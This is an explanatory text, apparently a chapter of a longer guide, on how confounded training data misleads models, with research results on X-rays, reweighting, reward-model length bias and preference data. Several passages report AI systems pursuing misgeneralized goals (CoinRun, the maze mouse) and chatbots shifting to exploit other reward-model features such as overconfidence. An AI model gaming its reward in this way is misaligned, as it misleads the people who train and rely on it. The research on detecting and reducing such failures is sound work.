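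Medical images can remain informative about a hidden factor after an obvious factor has been balanced. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system. The model reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it had a 78% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. They then built smaller test sets by pairing each fracture X-ray with a similar fracture-free one, and made the matching stricter each time.

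| What they matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and gender | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables, such as scanner, department and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

In the last test, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and gender had hardly changed the result, though a careful developer might well have considered it enough. Badgeley and colleagues could predict every patient and hospital variable from the X-rays better than chance, and identified the scanner model perfectly. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image model.

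Badgeley and colleagues balanced only the test data, so their results show what the model had learned but not whether balanced training data would have produced a working fracture detector. An Australian model by Gale and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley's team tested it in the same way, which shows that a good detector was possible. Its developers had twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures, and they cropped each image to the hip at much higher resolution. But the Australian model's test was easier, because its data had fewer recorded variables to match on.

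### Collecting again or repairing old data

If the company recorded expertise, it can balance the old ratings without collecting new ones. One method is *reweighting*, which gives each rating a weight of P(z) / P(z | x). Among detailed answers at the 80/20 split, an expert's rating gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a novice's gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted approval rate is then 0.60. The price is noise, because the result depends heavily on a few ratings from novices. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

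n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

At an 80/20 split, the effective sample size is 64% of the actual one, so 1,000 reweighted ratings are about as informative as 640 that were balanced from the start. The other method is *subsampling*, or discarding examples to balance the groups, as Landeiro and Culotta did with their Twitter data. Of 1,000 ratings of detailed answers, the company would keep all 200 from novices and 200 of the 800 from experts.

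| Split in the old data | Effective sample after reweighting | Sample kept after subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 96% | 80% |
| 80 / 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 90 / 10 | 36% | 20% |
| 99 / 1 | 4% | 2% |

With a 60/40 split, reweighting the old ratings reduces the effective sample size so little that new collection would be hard to justify on that basis. At 99/1, the company would need about 25,000 old ratings to match 1,000 new ones with random assignment. At 100/0, there is no overlap, so reweighting can't work. Reweighting also balances only the factors that someone recorded.

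Reddy, Bachu and colleagues compared several repairs on four image datasets. Three contain handwritten digits whose colours or textures follow from the digit in about 95% of the training images, but not in the test images, where there is no such link. The fourth contains photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise hair colour, which is linked to gender.

| Training data | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour |
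|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Only images without the link | 64.9% | 48.9% | 44.0% | 83.0% |
| All images, plus extra copies of those without the link | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| All images, plus variants from a diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

Discarding the linked images lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, presumably because so few images were left. Adding copies of the unlinked images, which works much like reweighting, helped on all four. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues got the best results by training a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the unlinked images and using it to make new ones. But with images from a conditional GAN, an older type of generator, accuracy on textured digits fell to 17.5%, far below the accuracy from training on the original images alone.

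### How much balancing is enough?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how reward models' accuracy changes with the correlation between two qualities in preference data. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses scored for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated a reward for each response, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and labelled the higher-reward response in each pair as preferred. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the two qualities, and trained reward models on the texts and labels, without the scores.

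They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data. They also tested it on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, where the correlation was −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
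| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test falls by less than two points, so the problem is easy to miss there. When the correlation is reversed, accuracy falls by almost seven points. Random guessing would get 50%. UltraFeedback as a whole has a correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without any balancing.

Accuracy fell fairly evenly, by about two points for each increase of 0.3 in the correlation. If the qualities were normally distributed, the first increase would add 0.07 bits of mutual information and the last would add 0.88, yet the first reduced accuracy slightly more. As in the chatbot example, even a weak remaining correlation is worth removing.

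Unlike the chatbot example, the experiment has no hidden factor. Both qualities affect the reward, and both are present in the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the loss to a shortage of informative examples. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict show which one matters more. By their formula for normally distributed qualities, the share of such pairs falls from 50% at zero correlation to 14% at 0.9. With unlimited data, the models could still learn the right rule.

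Earlier experiments with video games had suggested that a little variety in the training data helps a lot. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour, and more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

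A maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why small amounts can fail. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and heading for the corner instead of the cheese lowers the reward in a fraction α of training levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce such a mouse. Whether 2% is enough therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer trains.

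Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels in which the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, training keeps choosing levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The researchers proved that an idealised version of this method rules out the failure. In their experiments, existing versions resisted it better than training on random levels did, though not always. The method needs a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that is correct in them.

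Randomly assigning 2% of the company's ratings and pooling them with the rest would reduce the false gap only from 0.240 to 0.235. A few counterexamples can teach the agent the right rule because it can see the coin, but the reward model isn't given the rater's identity.

### Generated variants

Balanced data is expensive to collect by hand, and several 2026 papers describe generating it instead. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used Waterbirds, a standard image set in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. They cut out each bird and had an image generator paint four new backgrounds around it. They then trained a network to represent each bird the same way whatever the background, before teaching it to classify birds. Accuracy on the worst combination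 of bird type and background was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training.

The new images account for only part of the improvement. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the training on matching variants and used the images as ordinary extra examples, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%. In their comparison, GroupDRO, an older method that concentrates training on the worst-performing group, reached 91.6% without any generated images. They also used GroupDRO in the final stage of their own method. Their method's advantage over GroupDRO was much larger on a second dataset, MetaShift (81.7% against 67.1%). They list the method's sensitivity to the quality and diversity of the variants as a limitation.

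In text, a cue can't be separated from the content as cleanly as a background can be separated from a bird in an image. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that finds superficial cues used by text classifiers and rewrites examples without them. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and extreme words such as "all" in one sentence and "no one" in the other were a strong cue that they do. To remove this cue while keeping the contradiction, the system also had to remove three other cues that occurred with it. It may therefore be impossible to write two examples that differ in exactly one feature.

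Generation also fails for some examples, and developers have to decide what to do with them. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, changes surface cues by fixed rules. Examples without a valid variant keep their original weight, so any misleading link in them stays in the data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) keeps a generated pair only if a separate model confirms the intended verdict with the responses in either order, and drops an item after a fixed number of failed attempts. This check protects the labels, but the dropped items may well be the hard cases, which would make the remaining data unrepresentative in a new way.

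In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build pairs whose correct label is a tie. They take a preferred answer, change a feature that should not matter, such as its length, and label one of the two versions the winner at random, with equal probability. A language model trained on preferences can learn to rely on length because winning answers tend to be longer, or because length correlates with real quality and training attributes some of quality's effect to length. Ties counteract both causes because the winner is random and the two versions are equally good.

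In the simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse, a tie has a stronger corrective effect when the trained model gives its two versions more different scores. The strength is proportional to tanh(|m| / 2), where m is the score difference, so a tie between equally scored versions changes nothing. They therefore suggest using the ties with the largest score differences, and report that this reduced reliance on such features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. Their proof assumes that the ties carry little weight in training. Even then, an individual tie can increase the reliance, because the model readjusts its other weights.

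All these methods assign labels without asking anyone, so their users need to know in advance which features should not matter. The company does not know whether detail should matter. Suppose it generates a plain version of every detailed answer and a detailed version of every plain one, and copies the original rating to the new version. The model will then score both kinds at 0.66, the average of 0.78 and 0.54. This removes the false gap, but it would also remove the real gap at the second company in the first section, where detail does raise approval by 0.24. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to show the generated versions to randomly chosen raters and collect new ratings.

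## When does balancing fail or do harm?

A developer who balances data wants to break one link and leave everything else as it was. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which this succeeds. The form of balancing they studied makes the *label* independent of the hidden factor, whereas the company with the chatbot wants to make the *input* independent of it. Each training example gets the weight

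P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

This would be the wrong variable for the company to balance. In the original ratings, experts approve 86% of the answers they see and novices approve 46%. If the company reweighted the ratings until both groups approved 66%, experts would still see most of the detailed answers, so the model would learn approval rates of 69% for detailed answers and 63% for plain ones. About a quarter of the false gap would remain. Balancing the answers against expertise, as in the previous section, would fix this.

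### A graph where balancing works and two where it does not

Balancing the label makes more sense when the label influences the input, as when the animal in front of a camera determines what the picture looks like. Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into a part S, which has a causal link to the label but none to the hidden factor, and the rest, R. R includes the background and any features that depend on both. They require two things of the original training data:

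- Once we know Z, R gives no information about Y or S.
- Once we know Y, S gives no information about Z.

If both conditions hold, the model with the lowest error on the balanced data uses only S. Its error stays the same however the link between the label and the hidden factor changes, and no other model does better under such changes. This guarantee assumes that nothing else changes in deployment. The conditions are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

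Schrouff and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was small or large (below or above five). They covered the top of each picture with red or blue noise, and in the training data the colour strongly predicted the label. The causal graph is

S ← Y ← U → Z → R

where S is the shape of the digit, R is the noise, and U is an unobserved cause that links the label to the colour. With balanced data, the probability of a label given the picture is proportional to

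Σ_z P(s | y) · P(r | z) · P(y) · P(z) = P(s | y) · P(y) · Σ_z P(r | z) · P(z)

The last sum is the same for both labels, so the noise doesn't affect the prediction. Without balancing, P(y, z) would replace P(y) · P(z), and the sum would differ between labels.

The experiment agreed with the theory. A network trained on the unbalanced pictures was 94% accurate on similar pictures, 72% accurate when colour and label were unrelated, and 38% accurate on the worst combination of colour and label. Balancing raised the last two figures to 88% and 84%.

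In another version, the colour depended on the label as well as on Z. The noise was red only if both were 0, and blue otherwise. If a label of 0 means a small digit, and both values of each variable are equally common, then even after balancing, every red picture shows a small digit and two thirds of the blue ones show a large digit. Colour therefore still predicts the label when Z is known, which violates the first condition. The network was 90% accurate on pictures like those it had trained on, but 67% accurate when colour no longer depended on the label. It got every picture in the worst group wrong, presumably the large digits with red noise, which never occurred in training.

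Here the developer has again balanced the wrong variable, since the network's input includes the colour but not Z. Reweighting the pictures by colour would not help either, because the data contains no large red digits to give more weight to. The developer would have to collect some or change how the network is trained.

A third version had a second misleading feature, a green cross whose position was also related to the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced only the noise, and accuracy was 77% on data like the training data but 65% on data where neither feature was related to the label. Balancing the cross's position too should fix this if the position was recorded.

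### How balancing can interfere with regularisation

If a model still depends on the hidden factor after balancing, the developer may want to add a *regulariser*, a penalty that steers training towards models with a desired property. Schrouff and colleagues used one that penalised the network if its predictions for pictures with the same label depended on Z. When the digits' colour depended on both label and Z, the penalty markedly improved accuracy on the worst group. Small digits came in red or blue depending on Z, so the network could avoid the penalty by ignoring colour. With the green cross, however, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone.

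Balancing did not get in the way of the penalty in the first of these cases. It can do so when the input influences the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful. The graph is then

S → Y ← U → Z → R

and the label is a common effect of the review's content and the unobserved cause. As with the audited ratings in an earlier section, selecting examples by a common effect creates an association between its causes.

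Suppose half of the reviews on each of two websites are well written. Readers of site A find 90% of the well-written reviews and 40% of the others helpful. For site B, the figures are 60% and 10%. Writing quality is unrelated to the site, so penalizing any difference between the two sites' scores doesn't discourage the model from rewarding good writing. Suppose the developer then reweights the reviews so that helpful ones make up half of each site's total weight. Well-written reviews now make up 42% of site A's weight and 58% of site B's. A model that rewards good writing will therefore give site B higher scores on average, and the penalty will discourage it from rewarding good writing.

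Schrouff and colleagues found this effect in Amazon reviews, where Z determined which of two artificial endings they added to common words such as "the". With the original data and a medium or strong penalty, accuracy hardly depended on how the endings related to helpfulness in the test data. With balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy depend more on this relationship, and accuracy was lower overall. Balancing had changed the population that the penalty was meant for. For this graph, they advise using the penalty without balancing.

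On reviews whose endings were unrelated to helpfulness, the balanced model was slightly more accurate than the model trained on reviews where the two were linked, at 58% against 56%. The paper reports a large loss of accuracy from balancing alone, because the balanced model scored 57% and the other model 66%. But each of those scores comes from data like the model's own training data, so part of the 66% is due to the endings.

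In practice, developers rarely know the full graph. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that how a model responds to a penalty can help identify what went wrong. They tried this on celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. When they instead used the penalty on the original photographs, worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. This resembles the result with the green cross, so they suspect another confounder, although they found no single attribute clearly responsible.

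Other failures happen only because balancing discards examples. When Compton and colleagues kept the number of chest X-rays the same with and without balancing, balancing helped more consistently. Collecting more data would make up for that loss.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The green cross was already in the data when Schrouff and colleagues balanced the noise. A model that learns by trial and error can also learn to exploit other features after a developer has dealt with one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, as a chatbot, to get high scores from an existing reward model. Their training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points from the score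 for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained four chatbots for each value of λ.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty reduced length as intended. But the chatbots became less accurate on open questions and more confident in their answers, and their confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The rate at which they gave up correct answers when a user objected did not change significantly. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

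Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that reward models tend to score confident answers higher and that a length penalty discourages the caveats that make answers longer and less confident, so the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the shift. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%, and they tested only one chatbot and one reward model.

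They penalised length directly rather than balancing data. But if balancing covers only one of several features that a chatbot can exploit, the chatbot can also exploit the others. The company in the previous section balanced the level of detail, and its chatbot learned to use jargon instead.

In another experiment, they applied a published length correction to five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. This choice depends on the correlation *within* a prompt, and the average strength of that correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In four of the five models, longer answers to the same prompt now tended to score lower. A balanced collection could have the same problem if long and short answers win equally often overall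 but not for each kind of question.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always detect substitution. They constructed four cases in which every score on the fixed answers, including their true quality, is the same, but the chatbots start out different. After training, one chatbot improves without side effects, another improves but exploits a second feature, a third gets worse and exploits a second feature, and the fourth only gets worse. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine the answers that the chatbot writes after training, and measure both their quality and the features nobody tried to correct. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence.

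### What length balancing costs

Lamparth and colleagues write that balancing preference data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on "length-sensitive prompts", citing *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025). Bu, Huo and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 comparisons between answers to open questions. They balanced the data so that, for any difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. They also proposed their own method, which learns from each question how much length should count.

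| | Ordinary training | Length-balanced data | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 62.2% | 59.1% | 63.2% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Failures when raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 30.5% |
| Failures when raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 46.6% |

The failure rate in the third row more than doubled, but Bu and colleagues counted a pair as length-sensitive whenever the rater had chosen the longer answer, without judging whether the question called for a long one. A model that always picks the longer answer would never fail on these pairs and would fail on all the others. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a length-biased model trivially does well on such a subset. Any model that stops relying on length will therefore fail more often there, even if it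 has become better at judging quality.

The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, but models that rely on length have an advantage on this test. The accuracy figures imply that raters chose the longer answer in roughly 59% of the test pairs, so length helps predict their choices whether or not they care about it. As in deployment A, removing a link from the training data makes predictions worse where the link persists.

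Bu and colleagues also trained chatbots with these reward models and used GPT-4o to compare their answers. It rated the chatbot from the balanced data better in 25% of cases and the one from ordinary training better in 45%. The balanced-data chatbot's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the other and 198 for the chatbot they both started from. Balancing seems to have made the answers too short, although language models used as judges often favour long answers themselves.

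Balancing also reduces accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. When Bu and colleagues tested their reward models on other data, balancing reduced accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on conversations with an assistant and by 6.5 on technical questions. Singhal and colleagues, who introduced the balancing method in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), got better results on technical questions. Their reward model stayed more accurate than chance, and the chatbot trained with it wrote shorter answers that a simulated judge preferred. On another dataset, scores remained strongly correlated with length after balancing.

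Balancing can remove real signal. Suppose 60% of a company's comparisons concern questions that need an explanation, and raters choose the longer answer in 80% of them. The rest concern simple facts, and raters choose the longer answer in 40% of those. Longer answers win 64% of all comparisons. The company then randomly discards some of the comparisons that longer answers won, until longer and shorter answers win equally often. In the remaining data, longer answers win 69% of the time for explanations and 27% for facts. A model can still learn that explanations should be longer than facts, but it will underestimate the value of length for both.

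If the raters genuinely preferred longer answers, the company has lost information it needed. It could instead let the effect of length depend on the question, as Bu and colleagues did. Their chatbot's answers averaged 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them to an ordinarily trained chatbot's answers in 37% of cases and preferred the ordinary chatbot's in 28%. If the preference was partly due to confounding, for example because experts saw more of the long answers and approve more answers of any length, the company needs to balance length against expertise. Balancing length against the raters' choices can't show which explanation is correct.

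*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, proposes another fix, generating pairs of answers that separate content from verbosity. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the resulting chatbot did better in a comparison that corrects for length. However, the accuracy test of the reward model used only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so it cannot detect a bias toward short answers. The failure rate in Bu and colleagues' work has the reverse problem.

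### Should any single word predict the label?

Researchers who build datasets for language understanding have debated the same question about words instead of length. For example, a model should classify "The Friday show was not good" as negative. Suppose that 90% of the training sentences with "good" are positive, and so are 90% of those with "Friday", because the theatre invites its fans on Fridays.

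Gardner and colleagues argued in *Competency Problems* (2021) that *all* correlations between simple features and labels are spurious in a language-understanding task. Any word can occur in a context that reverses its meaning, so a model that understands language should not be able to get by on single words. In their ideal dataset, each word *w* satisfies

P(y | w) = 1 / (number of labels)

With two labels, half of the sentences containing "good" would be negative, as would half of those containing "Friday". A model could no longer classify the example sentence as positive just because it contains "good". For data collection, they suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include, which is a form of random assignment.

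Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words is not enough. They constructed a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition. But a model can memorise the four pairs of words without understanding any of them. It may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the developer would have to balance pairs of words too, so that half of the phrases with "not good" are positive. The same applies to combinations of three words, and so on. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text means balancing too many variables, because the text then no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky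 leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough signal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a point would be desirable. People often have to interpret a sentence without its context, so they rely on what is usually true. If a review breaks off after "The show was good", a reader will assume that it is positive. A model trained on Gardner and colleagues' ideal dataset would not learn to do this, because "good" is negative half of the time in that dataset. The balanced data differs from the sentences the model will process in use. Schwartz and Stanovsky apply the same argument to facts that hold by default but depend on the date, such as who is president.

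They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. For the rest, they suggest giving models more context, letting them abstain or ask the user when the context is unclear, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets. Asking the user would help with the review that breaks off, but it would not correct a model that has learned to rely on "Friday".

In 2022, the linguist and machine-learning researcher Jacob Eisenstein distinguished how informative a word is about the label from whether changing the word would change the label. In the example, "good" and "Friday" are equally informative, but replacing "good" with "bad" makes the sentence roughly positive, while replacing "Friday" with "Tuesday" leaves the label unchanged. In the four phrases, "good" is uninformative on its own, yet swapping it for "bad" reverses the label every time.

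By this test, the theatre should balance "Friday", unless its fans will keep coming on Fridays and it only wants to forecast reviews. It should not balance "good" in the training data, but should add enough sentences with "not good" for the model to learn what negation does. Gardner and colleagues' condition is still useful for a *test* set, because if half of the sentences containing "good" are positive, a model that ignores "not" will do no better than chance on them.

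The correlations alone are not enough to draw Eisenstein's distinction. Common sense settles the case of "Friday", but for the level of detail in a chatbot's answers, the company would need new ratings from randomly chosen raters, as in the previous section.

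## Which remedies work for human preference data?

In the chatbot example, raters approve or reject one answer at a time. Developers more often collect comparisons. Typically, a user types a question, the system shows two answers, and the user picks the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer such that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores each win half of the time, and an answer that scores 1 higher than the other wins about 73% of the time.

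### How comparisons become confounded

When a rater compares two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. Switching to comparisons therefore prevents the bias that arises when generous raters see more of the detailed answers. If every pair contains one detailed and one plain answer, experts and novices also see detailed answers equally often.

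Users judge answers to their own questions. Suppose experts write 80% of the technical questions and novices write 80% of the everyday ones. Experts pick the detailed answer in 70% of pairs and novices in 30%, whatever the question. The detailed answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of comparisons for technical questions and 38% for everyday ones. If the company assigned questions at random to equal numbers of experts and novices, the detailed answer would win 50% of comparisons for both kinds of question.

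The reward model therefore learns to favor detailed answers to technical questions, although the preference for detail depends only on who is asking. As in deployment A, this does no harm while the same kinds of people keep asking the same kinds of questions. The reward model fails if the company sells the chatbot to a school, where novices regularly ask technical questions.

A rater's aim can confound comparisons in the same way as expertise, because it affects both the prompt and the verdict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who believe they were the first to address this problem explicitly in preference data, imagine one group of raters who check whether a chatbot is helpful and another who check whether it is harmless. The first group asks for assistance, and the second tries to provoke harmful answers.

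### A case study with helpful and harmless answers

In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, raters judged answers in the helpful subset by how helpful they were and answers in the harmless subset by how harmless they were. The prompts in the two subsets differ considerably, so the data do not show how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge the answers to a prompt from the harmless subset. Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels so that every pair of answers was judged for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

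From this extended dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim, and varied how often the prompt matched the rater's aim. The share of matching prompts ranged from 100% in the first set, as in the original HH-RLHF, to 50% in the last, as random assignment would produce. Unlike their UltraFeedback experiment on correlated qualities, this one has a real confounder, the rater's aim. Each model received the aim as an input, but not the type of prompt.

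They compared three designs, all built on fixed text representations from Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The *base* model simply takes the aim as an additional input. The *multihead* model first summarises the prompt and answer without using the aim, and then has a separate output for each aim. The *adversarial* model adds a second network that tries to guess the aim from this summary. Training minimises

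(error in predicting preferences) − λ · (error in guessing the aim)

with λ = 1, so the summary improves when the guesses get worse. The intention is to discard whatever identifies the type of prompt and keep whatever makes an answer good. The next table shows accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

| Training prompts that match the aim | Base, mismatched cases | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched cases | Adversarial, matched |
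|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |

In the first row, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched cases, although the training data recorded every rater's aim correctly. Recording the aim doesn't help here because each aim occurs with only one type of prompt, so we can't tell from the data whether a verdict depends on the aim or the type of prompt. The more elaborate designs don't help either, and the adversarial one scores slightly lower than the rest.

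A few mismatched cases change this if the model can use them. When 10% of the training prompts were mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, more than half its gain from full randomisation, while the base model gained one point. With 20% mismatched, the adversarial model was more accurate on mismatched cases than the base model was after full randomisation.

Not all of the adversarial model's advantage comes from removing confounding. In the last row, the aim is unrelated to the prompt, so the second network has no relationship between them to detect, yet the adversarial model is still 0.8 points ahead of the multihead one. The results also depend on how well the synthetic labels represent real raters.

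### Assigning prompts to raters

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard. Judging by the table, a company can start by assigning only some of its prompts at random. About half of those prompts would match the rater's aim anyway, so the company would have to assign 20% of its prompts at random to get 10% mismatched cases.

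Even when random assignment is easy to arrange, it can make a model less accurate on matched cases. As the share of matching prompts fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy on these cases fell by 2.1 points for the adversarial model and 3.2 for the base model. If users will always write their own prompts in deployment, every case is a matched one, and the company would lose accuracy to gain an ability it does not need. A developer who wants helpful answers to ordinary requests and harmless answers to dangerous ones may find the original HH-RLHF sufficient. The confounding matters when a request's appearance doesn't match the kind of answer it needs, for example when a nurse's question about overdoses looks like a dangerous request.

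Raters also know less about a question that someone else wrote. A novice who receives a pharmacist's question may be unable to tell which answer is correct, and only the pharmacist knows what the answer was for. The company can get around the second problem by also assigning the aim, with an instruction to judge a given pair by helpfulness alone, but it can't assign expertise.

### Asking for aims and reasons

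The alternative is to let people keep their own questions and to ask them what they want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for short explanations of their choices, mainly where the model is least certain which features of the text matter.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested how much such explanations help. In their simulations, a robot arm handles one of two cubes, and the preferred recording is always the one in which it handles the larger cube. Each comparison comes with the reason that "the cube is larger". In the training data, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick up a cube and always blue when the task is to place one in a bin. The test swaps the colours.

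Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a recording as a vector φ and the reason as a vector ψ. It splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the first part's contribution to account for the rater's choice, and penalises any difference between the two recordings in the second part's contribution. A looser version only requires the difference in the first part's contribution to exceed the difference in the second's. Hwang and colleagues compared the strict version with a model that received no reasons and with one that used reasons only as an extra training signal.

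| Accuracy after the colour swap | 200 comparisons per task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, no reasons | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Picking up, reasons as extra signal | 54% | 61% | 62% | 76% |
| Picking up, ReCouPLe | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Placing, no reasons | 67% | 76% | 82% | 77% |
| Placing, reasons as extra signal | 73% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Placing, ReCouPLe | 75% | 85% | 94% | 92% |

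Hwang and colleagues write that the other two methods quickly stop improving because more comparisons only reinforce their reliance on colour. This fits the results on the placing task, where neither method did better with 2,000 comparisons than with 1,000, but not those on the picking task, where both were still improving. The figures are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

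ReCouPLe needs few reasons, which is the more useful result for a company. With 75% of the reasons missing, accuracy was 78% for picking up and 94% for placing, compared with 82% and 94% when none were missing. Varying the wording of the reasons did no harm, and accuracy on picking up rose from 82% to 87% with 16 paraphrases, such as "smaller cube is not picked".

ReCouPLe probably depends on overlap too. Size and colour are perfectly correlated within each task, so the model can distinguish "larger" from "red" only by combining tasks. In tests with camera images instead of measured positions and sizes, ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking up was 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four.

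A program generated all of these reasons, and they were all true. People may give a respectable reason for a choice that really depended on length, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain. Even honest reasons do not remove confounding by themselves. In the example with technical questions, experts would truthfully say they wanted detail and novices would say they wanted brevity, but detailed answers would still win 62% of the comparisons on those questions. The company would have to use the reasons to separate experts from novices.

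For that purpose, it should ask about the aim before showing the answers. A reason given afterwards partly depends on the answers, so adjusting for it could hide their effect.

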